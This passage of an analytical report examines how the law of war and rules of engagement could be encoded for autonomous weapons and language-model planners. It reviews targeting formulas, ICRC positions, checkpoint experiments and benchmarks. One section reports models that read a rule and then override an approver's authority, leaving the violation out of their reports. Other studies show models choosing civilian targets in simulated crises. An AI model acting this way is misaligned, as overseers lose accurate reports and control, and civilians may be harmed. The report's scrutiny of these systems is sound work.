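Step 5 matters most, because a "no" there leads directly to permission and skips the questions on precautions and excessive harm. A program that treated missing information as "no" would approve an attack on a street it had no data on. Arkin's governor had the same weakness when a cemetery was unmarked.

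### Three formulas

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, replaces some of these questions with arithmetic. (International humanitarian law is another name for the law of armed conflict.) The paper describes a hypothetical system that could take over all of a commander's targeting work, but leaves open whether anyone could build every part of it.

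The design follows the targeting cycle that NATO and the United States use. A commander analyses the goals of the operation, then the possible targets, then the available weapons, and assigns a weapon to a target. After the attack, the staff assess the result. Kwik and colleagues attach legal tests to these stages. They place the choice between targets under target analysis, and proportionality and the duty to minimise harm under weapons analysis. The attacker repeats the tests in more detail until the moment of firing.

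The tests use these variables:

- D is the set of available decisions. Each decision, such as Dx, combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it.
- MAx is the military advantage anticipated from Dx.
- IHx is the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects anticipated from Dx.
- p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage.

In slightly simplified notation, the formulas are:

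```
1. choice of target   if MAx ≈ MAy and IHx < IHy, select Dx, else select Dy
2. proportionality    if IHx / MAx ≤ p, Dx is legal, else Dx is illegal
3. minimising harm    select Dy if IHy / MAy < IHx / MAx for every other Dx
```

Formula 2 is a version of the proportionality rule, which *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) found to bind all parties in both international and civil wars. The rule forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, so the programmer added p.

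As printed, Formula 1 selects Dy whenever the two targets' military advantages differ, even if Dy offers less advantage and puts civilians in more danger. Testing would soon reveal this error. The law on choosing between targets applies only when they offer a similar advantage, so the formula should return no answer when the advantages differ.

### A radar station beside a workshop

Every number in this example is invented. An enemy radar station is next to a civilian workshop. A bomb would destroy the radar and wreck the workshop, which is full by day and usually empty at night. A small missile would disable the radar for a few hours and damage only the workshop's outer wall. Advantage and harm are scores on arbitrary scales, and p is 0.20.

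At night there is a 10 per cent chance that a shift is working in the workshop. The bomb's harm scores 4 if the workshop is empty and 44 if it is occupied, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 44 = 8.

| Option | MA | IH | IH / MA | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb by day | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | Illegal |
| Bomb at night | 80 | 8 | 0.10 | Legal |
| Missile at night | 16 | 2 | 0.125 | Legal |

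Formula 3 selects the bomb at night because it has the lowest ratio.

If the chance of a night shift is 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the bomb's expected harm rises to 12 and its ratio to 0.15. The bomb is still legal, but the missile now has the lower ratio, so formula 3 selects it. Above 30 per cent, the bomb becomes illegal because its ratio exceeds 0.20. The system's choice therefore depends on how well someone has observed the workshop's working hours.

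The score for advantage matters as much as the risk to the workers. If the chance is again 10 per cent, but a second radar turns out to cover the same airspace, the bomb's advantage falls from 80 to 35. Its ratio is then 0.23, and the attack is illegal although the risk to the workers is unchanged. Proportionality should work this way, but an optimistic score for advantage can therefore make almost any attack legal.

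The first result is also odd, because a test meant to minimise harm selects the option with four times as much expected harm. Kwik and colleagues use the ratio because the law requires only feasible precautions, and commanders may reject one that would reduce their military advantage too much. But if the operation needs the radar off for only a few hours, the missile is enough, and it is hard to see why the bomb's extra advantage should count. A better formula would select the least harmful option that achieves the goal.

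The design has a separate test for the commander's goals, expressed as minimum scores, but it runs every test on the full set of options, and an option must pass them all. If the goal requires an advantage of at least 50 and the chance of a night shift is 20 per cent, the missile passes the minimisation test but fails the goal. The bomb meets the goal and is proportionate, but fails minimisation because the missile has a better ratio. No option is left, so the system would wrongly report that no lawful attack could achieve the goal, although the workshop would at least be spared. Applying the goal first and then minimising harm among the remaining options would fix the error.

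*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), a later version, replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, Civ, which falls as harm rises. Its proportionality test approves a decision when military advantage, MA, satisfies MA ≤ p × Civ. The printed inequality is backwards, because a greater military advantage makes an attack harder to approve. If Civ is 1/IH, the original test becomes MA × Civ ≥ 1/p. This error is easy to correct because the rule is written out, but a mistake in the scores would be much harder to see.

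### Where the scores come from

Kwik and colleagues propose that human annotators give each possible result of an attack a score for every value at stake, such as military advantage or civilian life. A machine-learning model would then learn to predict the scores for new results. Another module would estimate how likely each result was, and the system would calculate the average score weighted by likelihood, as in the 8 for the bomb.

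In the 2023 version, some scores could be calculated by a formula from the weapon's properties and the number of people nearby, or supplied by a commander. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is assigning these scores, not balancing them. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much less clear whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside, and equally reasonable commanders could disagree about attacking an enemy headquarters meeting in either building.

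The law allows for such disagreement by accepting any judgement that a reasonable commander could have made in the circumstances. A single value of p replaces that range of acceptable judgements with one threshold, which depends on the scoring scales as well as on the law. If the annotators had scored advantage out of 200 instead of 100, the same p would have permitted twice as much harm.

Rare disasters are another problem, because the 2023 version considers only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening, meaning a probability above some threshold. If the threshold were 15 per cent, the night shift workers would drop out of the calculation, the bomb's expected harm would fall from 8 to 3.6, and the system would approve its use. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a fixed threshold of certainty does not reflect how targeting works in practice.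 The designers returned to the problem in *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024).

Zając's (2023) paper on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, explains why harm is easier to score than military advantage. Estimating harm is mostly "physics, not ethics", and armed forces already use software for it. The estimate can include indirect deaths, such as those caused when a strike on a bridge cuts the power to a city, provided that somebody has listed the important infrastructure beforehand. Military advantage can almost never be calculated this way. Destroying one tank may hardly matter, unless it is blocking the road that a major offensive needs.

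Zając proposes three ways to avoid the calculation. Armed forces could use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or a commander could judge proportionality before a planned strike. In a conventional war of attrition, they could also give each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", the amount of civilian harm that destroying it would justify. The first two are convincing as long as the facts do not change before the strike. The price tag is weaker because, as in Zając's tank example, a value fixed in advance cannot reflect which tank is blocking the road.

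### Three difficulties with following law

In *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow law because they do it so easily. The paper identifies three difficulties for a machine.

Laws range from rules as specific as a computer command, which gives an exact action for an exact condition, to rules as general as "treat people with respect", which require further rules for each situation. The checklist has the same range. "Do not attack anything on the no-strike list" needs no further rules, while "take all feasible precautions" could mean changing the weapon, the hour or the direction of approach. Kwik and colleagues give every test the same "if … then" form, but this only moves the general part of a rule into the scores.

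Legal words also mean different things to different communities. A treaty rule on operations at sea and in the air requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule permits much more under a low standard of reasonableness than under a high one. In the formulas, the value of p likewise determines how much a rule permits. Two allied navies could install identical software, set p differently, and both believe they had encoded the same law.

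Finally, no rule applies alone. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime, but a program would not find the word "assassination" in the rule. In Schieman's other example, the First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. ROE in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be giving medical care, partly because such vehicles often collected weapons and intelligence after a fight. A program that checked for the emblem would approve the attack. The Convention's purpose of helping the wounded counts against the attack, but neither the Convention nor the ROE settles how much weight to give that purpose.

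One objection is that a machine does not need to follow the law as long as its behaviour complies with it. Schieman has some sympathy for this but replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn only something close to the law. It might learn not to target civilians *other things being equal*, when the real rule has no such condition, and nobody could tell from outside which rule it had learned. Schieman adds that machine learning copes badly with cases unlike its training data, which was a fair point in early 2024 but is weaker now that models handle many unfamiliar tasks. The argument about not knowing what a model has learned is still strong.

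The design by Kwik and colleagues answers part of this objection, because its legal tests are explicit and anyone can inspect them. But its scores may come from a trained model. If the annotators tended to give low scores to harm in poor districts, the model would learn to do the same, and the explicit test would pass the resulting attacks as proportionate.

### Judgements that people must make

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper updated in 2026, holds that it is not enough for a system to make these judgements well. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision. This includes determining whether an object is a military objective (steps 3 and 4 of the checklist) and whether the machine's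 processes are good enough for the attack.

The ICRC bases this partly on the wording of the law, which assigns some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Other lawyers read the same rules as requiring a particular analysis, whoever or whatever completes it. On that reading, a machine that analysed attacks as well as a person does could satisfy the law.

For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC's view has a demanding consequence. A person who chooses one target has one attack to judge. A person who activates a weapon that will choose its own targets has to judge all the attacks it might make:

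```
for every strike s that could occur in the area while the weapon is active:
    lawful(s)
```

If the weapon searches all night for radars, its user needs to know about any workshop beside each radar, including radars that the enemy might move after the launch. The ICRC concludes that users can know this only if they strictly limit the area, the time and the kinds of target.

Some kinds of target are harder to classify than others. Warships, tanks and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their status is fairly stable. A civilian truck that an army uses to carry troops is a military objective only while it does so, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish it from the same model carrying refugees. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look in sensor data like one about to raise it.

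The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, along with those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians are present. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not justify a blanket ban, because it concerns how forces use weapons and not the weapons themselves. It accepts that the duty limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons. Both positions leave the judgement about a particular attack to a commander.

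### Support without a verdict

Software can help with a legal judgement without making it. Zurek and colleagues designed each test as a separate module, so that a commander could do most of the work personally and consult one module on proportionality. The ICRC's paper does not cover tools that only advise, but its distinction between technical tasks and legal decisions is compatible with them.

The objection is that people can end up following advice instead of deciding for themselves. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns that overreliance on computer models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. In 2011, for example, the United States introduced cut-off values, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. These values determined who reviewed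 an attack and were never a legal limit, but Dorsey argues that such a number still influences what people regard as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

How the software presents its results therefore matters. A screen that showed "0.10: LEGAL" for the night bombing could lead a tired officer to approve it. A better screen would leave out the verdict and show the separate estimates, along with a note that the choice of weapon changes if the chance of a night shift is above 15 per cent. The officer could then send a drone to look at the workshop. The arithmetic is useful here for finding the estimate that most needs checking, and it works even if nobody agrees on p, because the officer can try several values.

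### What "attack is permitted" brings with it

If someone added the Sanremo catalogue's measure 30A, on attacks against military objectives, to the encoded profile, its record would have the same few fields as the others. In the notation of the U-turn example, the record and its meaning differ:

```
as recorded:  InArea, MilitaryObjective                              ⇒P  Attack
as meant:     InArea, MilitaryObjective, passes the other questions  ⇒P  Attack
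```

The measure resolves only step 1, and only when combined with a measure from series 20. The term "military objectives" makes steps 3 and 4 apply, because its legal definition requires both contribution and advantage. Steps 7 to 10 also apply, although the measure does not mention them, because drafters deliberately leave the law out of ROE.

An encoder should therefore give the record a field for each remaining question, with the answer, the name of the person who gave it and the time it was given. A blank field should block the attack. The time matters because step 11 permits the attack only while the circumstances stay the same, and a "no" at step 5 may be out of date once the workshop opens in the morning.

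ROE can also make some of the legal tests unnecessary. Under the Handbook, a commander can ban any attack with foreseeable harm to civilians, or with more than a specified number of casualties. Such bans normally apply to the mission and not to self-defence. Under a complete ban, an attack that is likely to harm civilians stops at step 6, and nobody has to decide whether the harm would be excessive. Kwik and colleagues, Zając and the ICRC similarly find autonomous attacks easiest to justify where there are no civilians to harm.

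The ban would make the force give up some lawful attacks. In the example, it would rule out the missile as well as the bomb, because even the missile would damage the workshop's wall. If the radar stood alone on a headland, the program would have to look up the authority and the lists and establish that nobody was nearby. A person would still have to decide whether destroying the radar offered a definite advantage that night.

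## Language models that read written rules of engagement

For all the systems described so far, somebody first has to turn the rules into data. A language model can skip that step. Given measure 421 and its annex as prose, it can apply them to a situation described in words and explain its answer in words. Working from the prose might also preserve the definitions, purposes and exceptions that a numbered code leaves out.

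In an early example, *Ethics, Rules of Engagement, and AI*, Feldman, Dant and Rosenbluth (2022) used GPT-3 to map how ideas about ROE relate to one another. They prompted the model repeatedly, fed its answers back in as new prompts, and linked the ideas that came up together. They hoped to place a subordinate's behaviour on such a map and see whether it matched the commander's intent. They could check a trial map of Central America against real geography, but no such reference exists for military ethics, so the user had to decide which answers belonged on that map.

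### A checkpoint under thirty rules

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, have models apply rules directly. Their system runs a simulated military checkpoint with drones, ground vehicles and robots. An operator types a command, such as "Move the drone to the east gate", and the system works through these steps:

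1. A retriever compares the command with 30 written rules and picks the three most similar.
2. Software builds a prompt from the command, those three rules, the position and status of each machine, and fixed instructions.
3. A language model, the planner, returns a list of machines with a command for each.
4. A judge checks the plan against the rules and the operator's intention. The judge is the same language model with a different prompt.
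5. Software sends the approved commands to the machines.
6. The machines report back, and the judge checks whether the planned action took place.

Ten of the rules are ROE, ten cover workflow (WF) and ten cover what each machine can do. All are English sentences with an identifier and a priority. The ROE are:

| Rule | Priority | Content, in outline | Nearest equivalent in real catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
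| ROE-01 | Critical | No violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent | Measure 421, which is a permission |
| ROE-02 | Critical | Identify unknown vehicles and people before escalating | NATO's series 23 |
| ROE-03 | Critical | Try de-escalation before containment or force | Peaceful alternatives, in the law of self-defence |
| ROE-04 | High | Keep a distance until identity and intent are clear | Sanremo 50B, which has a blank for the distance |
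| ROE-05 | Critical | Operators cannot override safety or the ROE | The rule that commanders may not exceed their authority |
| ROE-06 | High | No pursuit beyond the perimeter without authorisation | NATO's series 10, on positioning |
| ROE-07 | High | Stay out of restricted zones unless there is a verified threat | Sanremo 50A |
| ROE-08 | High | Only observe and report if non-combatants may be present | Sanremo's optional ban on foreseeable civilian harm |
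| ROE-09 | Critical | Current sensor data must justify any harmful action | None |
| ROE-10 | Critical | If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring | None |

Most of the subjects are familiar, but the priority column is new. The published parts of MC 362/1 and the Sanremo Handbook do not rank their measures, so someone has to work out whether 24B overrides 20C. They also have nothing like ROE-10, which applies when the facts are unclear. NATO's default applies only when no rule addresses the situation.

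The researchers could add these features easily because they were writing for one checkpoint and had no allies to satisfy. But the ranking is coarse. Six of the ten ROE are critical and four are high, so the levels cannot settle a conflict between two critical rules. The workflow rules have a similar problem. WF-03 and WF-06 both have high priority, but WF-03 requires at least one machine at every gate at all times, while WF-06 allows every machine to be sent elsewhere if a confirmed threat requires it.

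The set also lacks much of what a real profile contains, including dormant and retained rules, a provision for self-defence, and a definition of hostile intent. ROE-01 forbids force until sensors confirm hostile intent, but no rule authorises force once they do, so it would be permitted only in the weak sense of the U-turn example. ROE-06 requires authorisation without naming anyone who can give it. ROE-10 works only if the model recognises that intent is ambiguous, so a model that wrongly concludes that a driver is hostile will never apply the default.

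### Three rules at a time

Solanki and colleagues describe their retriever as searching by meaning, but its two tests compare wording. One measures how closely two strings of text resemble each other, and the other measures how many words they share. For one of the test commands, counting every word, the second test gives:

```
similarity  =  words in both  /  distinct words in either

"Send all assets to the east gate immediately"
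   with WF-03  (keep a machine at each gate)         3 / 16  =  0.19
   with ROE-05 (operators cannot override the ROE)   0 / 16  =  0
```

ROE-05 exists for orders like this one, yet only the comparison of strings could bring it into the prompt.

In the worked example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the retriever selects WF-01 (the inspection procedure), ROE-02 and ROE-07. The planner therefore receives neither ROE-01, on force, nor ROE-10, the default for unclear intent, although an unknown vehicle is the obvious case for ROE-10. The retriever apparently doesn't use priority to select rules, since ROE-07 ranks below both omitted rules.

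The example prompt also words ROE-07 differently, as "Protect restricted zone access points". In the full list, the rule requires machines to stay out of restricted zones. Solanki and colleagues call the prompt simplified, so this may only be shorthand. If the planner did receive that text, ROE-07 had two meanings, as with NATO's measure 132, and the planner might have sent a robot into a restricted zone to protect it.

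A real profile with annexes would be harder to search. A report of a man with a phone on a hill shares no significant word with measure 421. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, note that models can fail to find the rule they need when a rule set is long and full of cross-references. This is easy to fix for the checkpoint, because all 30 rules fit on about a page and could go into every prompt.

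### Ten missions

The team tested four open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which saves memory by storing each number in the model more coarsely, and ran them on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Each model received the same ten commands. The published success rates fit these counts:

| Type of command | Commands | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
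|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown vehicle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery after an incident | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several events at once | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Order that breaks a rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

Under a stricter standard, which required the model to perform every action exactly as specified and break no rules, LLaMA fell to seven while Gemma stayed at ten. Average mission time ranged from 4.17 seconds (Gemma) to 6.79 seconds (Qwen).

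Ten successes out of ten is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed one mission in five would still pass all ten about one time in nine. The verdicts in the table come from the judge, so each model evaluated its own plans. The team did not run the system without the retriever or without the judge, so the results do not show how much either contributes.

Only one command, the order to send everything to the east gate, would directly violate a rule, in this case a workflow rule about covering the gates. The example prompt already contains a fixed instruction to maintain gate coverage, so a model could pass even if the retriever found nothing useful. None of the commands calls for force, and the machines' listed roles are watching, blocking and giving warnings. The experiment therefore shows that a small model on an ordinary computer can send drones to the right gates under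 written constraints, but it does not test ROE-01.

### Knowing the law and planning within it

Larger studies have tested models on the law of war itself. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. The models answered without seeing the texts. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, with more errors on questions involving ambiguity or proportionality. The answer key is also American, so a high score would not show that a model knew what a French or German unit may do.

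Models are also fairly good at recognising blatantly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment with 322 prompts that asked for violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the eight models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts.

Writing a lawful plan is harder. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models draft plans for 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. Military lawyers turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models applied them to the plans. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal constraint arose, and Llama-3.2-3B at 31.0 per cent. Compressing the three smallest models to 4-bit precision reduced their compliance to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. The checkpoint's planners are different models with a simpler task, but they are also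 small and compressed to 4 bits.

Most violations happened because the model had not identified a constraint, but a model can also identify a constraint and still violate it. In one scenario, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 cited proportionality in its plan and forbade tanks to fire at the building, but it also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that these were in the shared courtyard. An explosion there could have killed the patients.

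The models also struggled when information was missing. After the team removed 60 per cent of the sentences in each scenario, the quality score of Claude Opus 4.6's plans dropped from 0.84 to 0.52. In this situation, which ROE-10 is meant for, models often fell back on something simple, such as comparing troop numbers, and did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification.

Models also differ in how much harm their decisions allow. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models, and all three sometimes chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Choosing a model is therefore a little like setting p in the targeting formulas without recording its value.

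Newer models will probably score better on all these tests, especially at noticing constraints. The improvement will help less with terms such as "imminent", because nations disagree about what they mean.

### One question, two answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models which side should win in 500 American appeal cases that had split the judges. They asked each model each question 20 times, in identical words and with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Claude 3.5 picked different sides across the repeats on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to the same arguments.

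Armed forces could reduce this variation by running one model on fixed hardware and software, so that the same text always produced the same answer. But the text would still vary, because two lookouts who see the same boat will not report it in the same words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. For most of them, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that newer models were also unstable when interpreting the ordinary meaning of legal terms.

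People's readings vary too, as Gaston's interviews with soldiers showed, so variation alone does not disqualify a model. But it means nobody can prove in advance how the model will read an annex. An officer can review all 18 runs of the Naval Postgraduate School's search mission, but there are too many ways of describing a boat to review them all, so testing can only estimate how often the model misreads the rules.

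Adding a judge helps only if the judge makes different mistakes from the planner. In the appeal cases, pairs of models agreed with each other 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but each model agreed with the court only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. The models may have agreed because their training was similar or because the case summaries favoured one side. In both cases, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. In the checkpoint system, the planner and judge are the same model.

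There may also be no single right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes that one correct answer exists. A model that returns one meaning of "imminent", regardless of whose forces are involved, fixes a definition that the alliance left to each nation. A majority vote over 20 runs would hide the problem, because a vote of 11 to 9 and a vote of 20 to 0 produce the same output.

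### Reading a rule and then breaking it

A model may read a rule correctly and still not follow it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated offices, on tasks they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. Test software prompted the models to complete the task and prompted them again whenever they stopped early. Almost all the violations came after the model had read the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the model had also written the rule down. Models broke a rule more often when it appeared in a workplace document than when the user stated it, and their final reports often omitted the violation.

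In a military system, the profile and its annexes would correspond to the workplace documents, and the operator to the user. ROE-05 forbids operators from overriding the rules, but the planner receives it as an ordinary sentence in the same prompt as an operator's conflicting command.

### Prose against logic

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, compared prose with formal encoding directly. In the prose version, a model read the whole policy along with each case. In the logic version, a language model translated the policy into a logic program once. For each case, another model then extracted the facts, and a conventional solver worked out the answer. These are the shares of exactly correct answers across four open models:

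| Rules | Policy as prose | Policy as logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball player transactions | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

Logic did better where the rules depend on countable facts. It did not consistently improve results on workplace conduct, where the model has already made the difficult judgement in extracting the facts. ROE contain both kinds of rule. Sanremo measure 31C, which counts means of identification, resembles the baggage rules, while measure 421 is closer to workplace conduct.

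The logic version was also less affected by rewording. When Nair and colleagues rephrased the tax cases, the prose version got none right, while the logic version still got 24 to 29 per cent right. But all four models scored exactly 31 per cent on the original cases, which suggests a fault in the shared translation. A faulty encoding gives the same wrong answer every time, which is dangerous if nobody checks it, but a lawyer who finds the fault has to correct it only once.

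That advantage disappears if a model writes a new encoding for every case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on difficult questions about taxes, baggage, housing and immigration, with mixed results. Given worked examples, o3 raised its baggage score from 37.8 to 90.8 per cent by writing a program first, but GPT-5.1 did better on immigration appeals when it answered directly.

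### A model inside fixed checks

Several recent systems split the work between a model and ordinary code. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) have models answer narrow questions about a contract, then apply formal rules to determine whether it complies with company policy. *SCOPE* (2026) turns a written policy into small decisions, which models make and fixed code connects.

Li and colleagues have evidence from military law that narrow questions help models judge legality. On 27 scenarios, models agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average when they used the lawyers' checklists, and 71.1 per cent when they judged legality freely. They wrongly judged 20.0 per cent of lawful plans unlawful without the checklists and 6.2 per cent with them.

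Models can also help write the fixed part. *interwhen* (2026) has a model turn a policy into a formal specification, then write a checker and a proof that the checker matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the original text and that its rules do not conflict. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding work on translating English obligations, permissions and prohibitions into logic, and its *Disruption Opportunity* lists applying ROE as a possible use.

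Fixed code is most useful between the model and the action. *Concordat* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that cannot change a booking until the customer has said yes, mostly because the software withholds the tools it would need. The agent made no unconfirmed changes in any run. In one run with impatient customers, an ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks. Eight of those tasks still earned full marks because the final booking was correct, so scoring a mission only by its outcome can miss broken rules. The restricted agent completed slightly fewer tasks with one model, mainly because it passed customers to a human after repeated refusals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

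A patrol ship could handle disabling fire under measure 24B in a similar way:

```
code     Is 24B in force here, and has the named commander released it?
model    Which reports suggest that the vessel is refusing to comply?
model    Which passages in the annexes bear on this case?
person   Is disabling fire lawful and justified?
code     Offer the firing command only if 24B is released and the person agrees.
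```

Self-defence would have to be handled separately. In this arrangement the model never controls the gun, so variation in its interpretation of the annexes cannot unlock a weapon. If repeated runs select conflicting passages, the screen should show them all, because the captain needs to know that the annexes support more than one reading.

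## Current proposals to govern military AI through rules of engagement

Somebody with authority has to impose limits on military AI, such as a rule that a ship's software may unlock a gun only after a named commander and the captain have both agreed. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that ROE are the right place for such limits. His reasons are that ROE already combine political, military and legal concerns, can differ from one use of AI to the next, can change during a mission, and are familiar to armed forces.

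His proposal mainly gives new rules to people. A proposal from November 2026 would turn the rules into clauses that a device carries out.

### Rules for the people who use AI

The Lieber Institute post lists subjects for new rules and leaves the wording to drafters. The last column below considers how far software could check each one:

| Subject of the rule | Whom it would bind | What software could check |
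|---|---|---|
| Zones and tasks for which operators may use AI | Operator | Position, and the task if tasks have fixed names |
| Direct, shared or supervisory human control | Commander and operator | Which mode is on, but not whether anyone is paying attention |
| Time checks, and instructions to engage or spare specific targets | Operator, system or both | The clock, and an identified target against a list |
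| Reports of unexpected events | System and operator | Whether a report went out |
| Decisions reserved for a higher commander | Operator or commander | Whether a signed approval exists |
| When to get legal advice or review an algorithm again | Commander | Whether the last review covered the current software |

(Under supervisory control, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene.)

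Most of these rules bind a commander or operator, so they would fit easily into existing catalogues. Only the instructions on targets and the duty to report apply to the machine itself, which is a small step towards the weapon-specific rules that Boddens Hosang expects. The duty to report is the harder of the two to program. A system can easily flag a lost radio link, but it may not recognise that a crowd at a checkpoint is a wedding party, and its operator most needs to hear about the events it misses.

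Vestner also values ROE for their flexibility, because commanders can change the parameters delegated to their level. He thinks this could help with systems that learn from new data. But any other change has to go back up the chain of command, which can be slow. In 1990, a request from Hong Kong for four minor changes was still awaiting a minister's approval after 13 days. A system that retrains overnight would have changed many times by then. Suspending permission to use a system whenever its software changes would be safer than trying to rewrite the rules at the same speed.

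### Rules as clauses that a device carries out

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They designed it mostly for AI agents that make payments and contracts for companies, but one part covers defence. There it would work like this:

1. A defence ministry enters each autonomous system in a registry. The entry ties the system to the ministry as the responsible legal person, without showing the ministry's name, and to a cryptographic fingerprint of the system's software.
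2. Officers approve the ROE, targeting directives, commander's intent and mission plan as "smart legal instruments", which pair ordinary text with clauses that a program can evaluate. A legal officer reviews them.
3. Before the system acts, a program called the legal interlock checks that the running software matches the registry, then tests the action against the clauses.
4. The interlock allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards the question to the "control plane", the server that holds the system's current legal status.
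5. A dedicated chip on board applies the clauses that have to work without a radio link. A denial or a cancelled authority then takes effect in hardware.
6. The interlock records its verdict and the version of the clause it used.

The fingerprint handles the learning system better than a faster amendment would. If retraining changes the software after its legal review, the next check will detect the mismatch, and the instruments can withdraw the system's authority. AULA also sets a "permission ceiling", so a system that directs others can pass on only authority it already has. A drone in a swarm could not have wider permissions than the lead drone, just as a NATO ship may not exceed the permissions the Council granted to the force.

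AULA's general design normally escalates an action outside an agent's recorded scope to a designated person instead of refusing it outright. This suits a company, where that person can often enlarge the scope, but a ship's captain can't approve an attack that the Council hasn't authorised. A request for a measure that hasn't been authorised therefore has to go to someone who can grant it, and the weapon has to hold fire in the meantime. The defence section allows either denial or escalation for engagements outside the rules, so drafters would have to choose.

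Blycha and colleagues express only some terms as formulas. A clause can compare a position with a boundary, while software they call a semantic evaluator assesses standards written in ordinary language. In an attack, the evaluator may inform judgements on distinction and proportionality, but the commander and legal officer must make them. This requirement is close to the ICRC's position.

### Several officers for one attack

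Planners could mark a class of engagement as needing approval from several officers, such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer would have a separately administered interlock that contributes one share of a digital credential when its verdict is "allow". The weapon could fire only with every share, or with a number set in the clause, so one hacked interlock could not release it alone.

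However, an interlock can return "allow" by applying clauses that its officer approved before the mission, so both interlocks may allow an attack when neither officer has seen the target. If planners want both officers to make a fresh decision, the clauses must escalate every such attack to them.

Two checks also help less when they rely on the same evidence. If each check wrongly passes one unlawful attack in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will pass one in a hundred. If their mistakes come from a shared sensor, such as one that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the figure is closer to one in ten. Blycha and colleagues recognise this problem and want the safeguards to use different mechanisms, models and organisations.

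Extra approvals also take time. If two officers each have a 90 per cent chance of answering in time, independently of each other, both will do so on 81 per cent of occasions. Requiring any two out of three officers raises that to about 97 per cent. Even this would be too unreliable for self-defence, so the clause should not cover it. A drone without a radio link cannot collect new approvals, so it has to hold fire or rely on approvals it received before losing contact.

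### A rescue drone in the mountains

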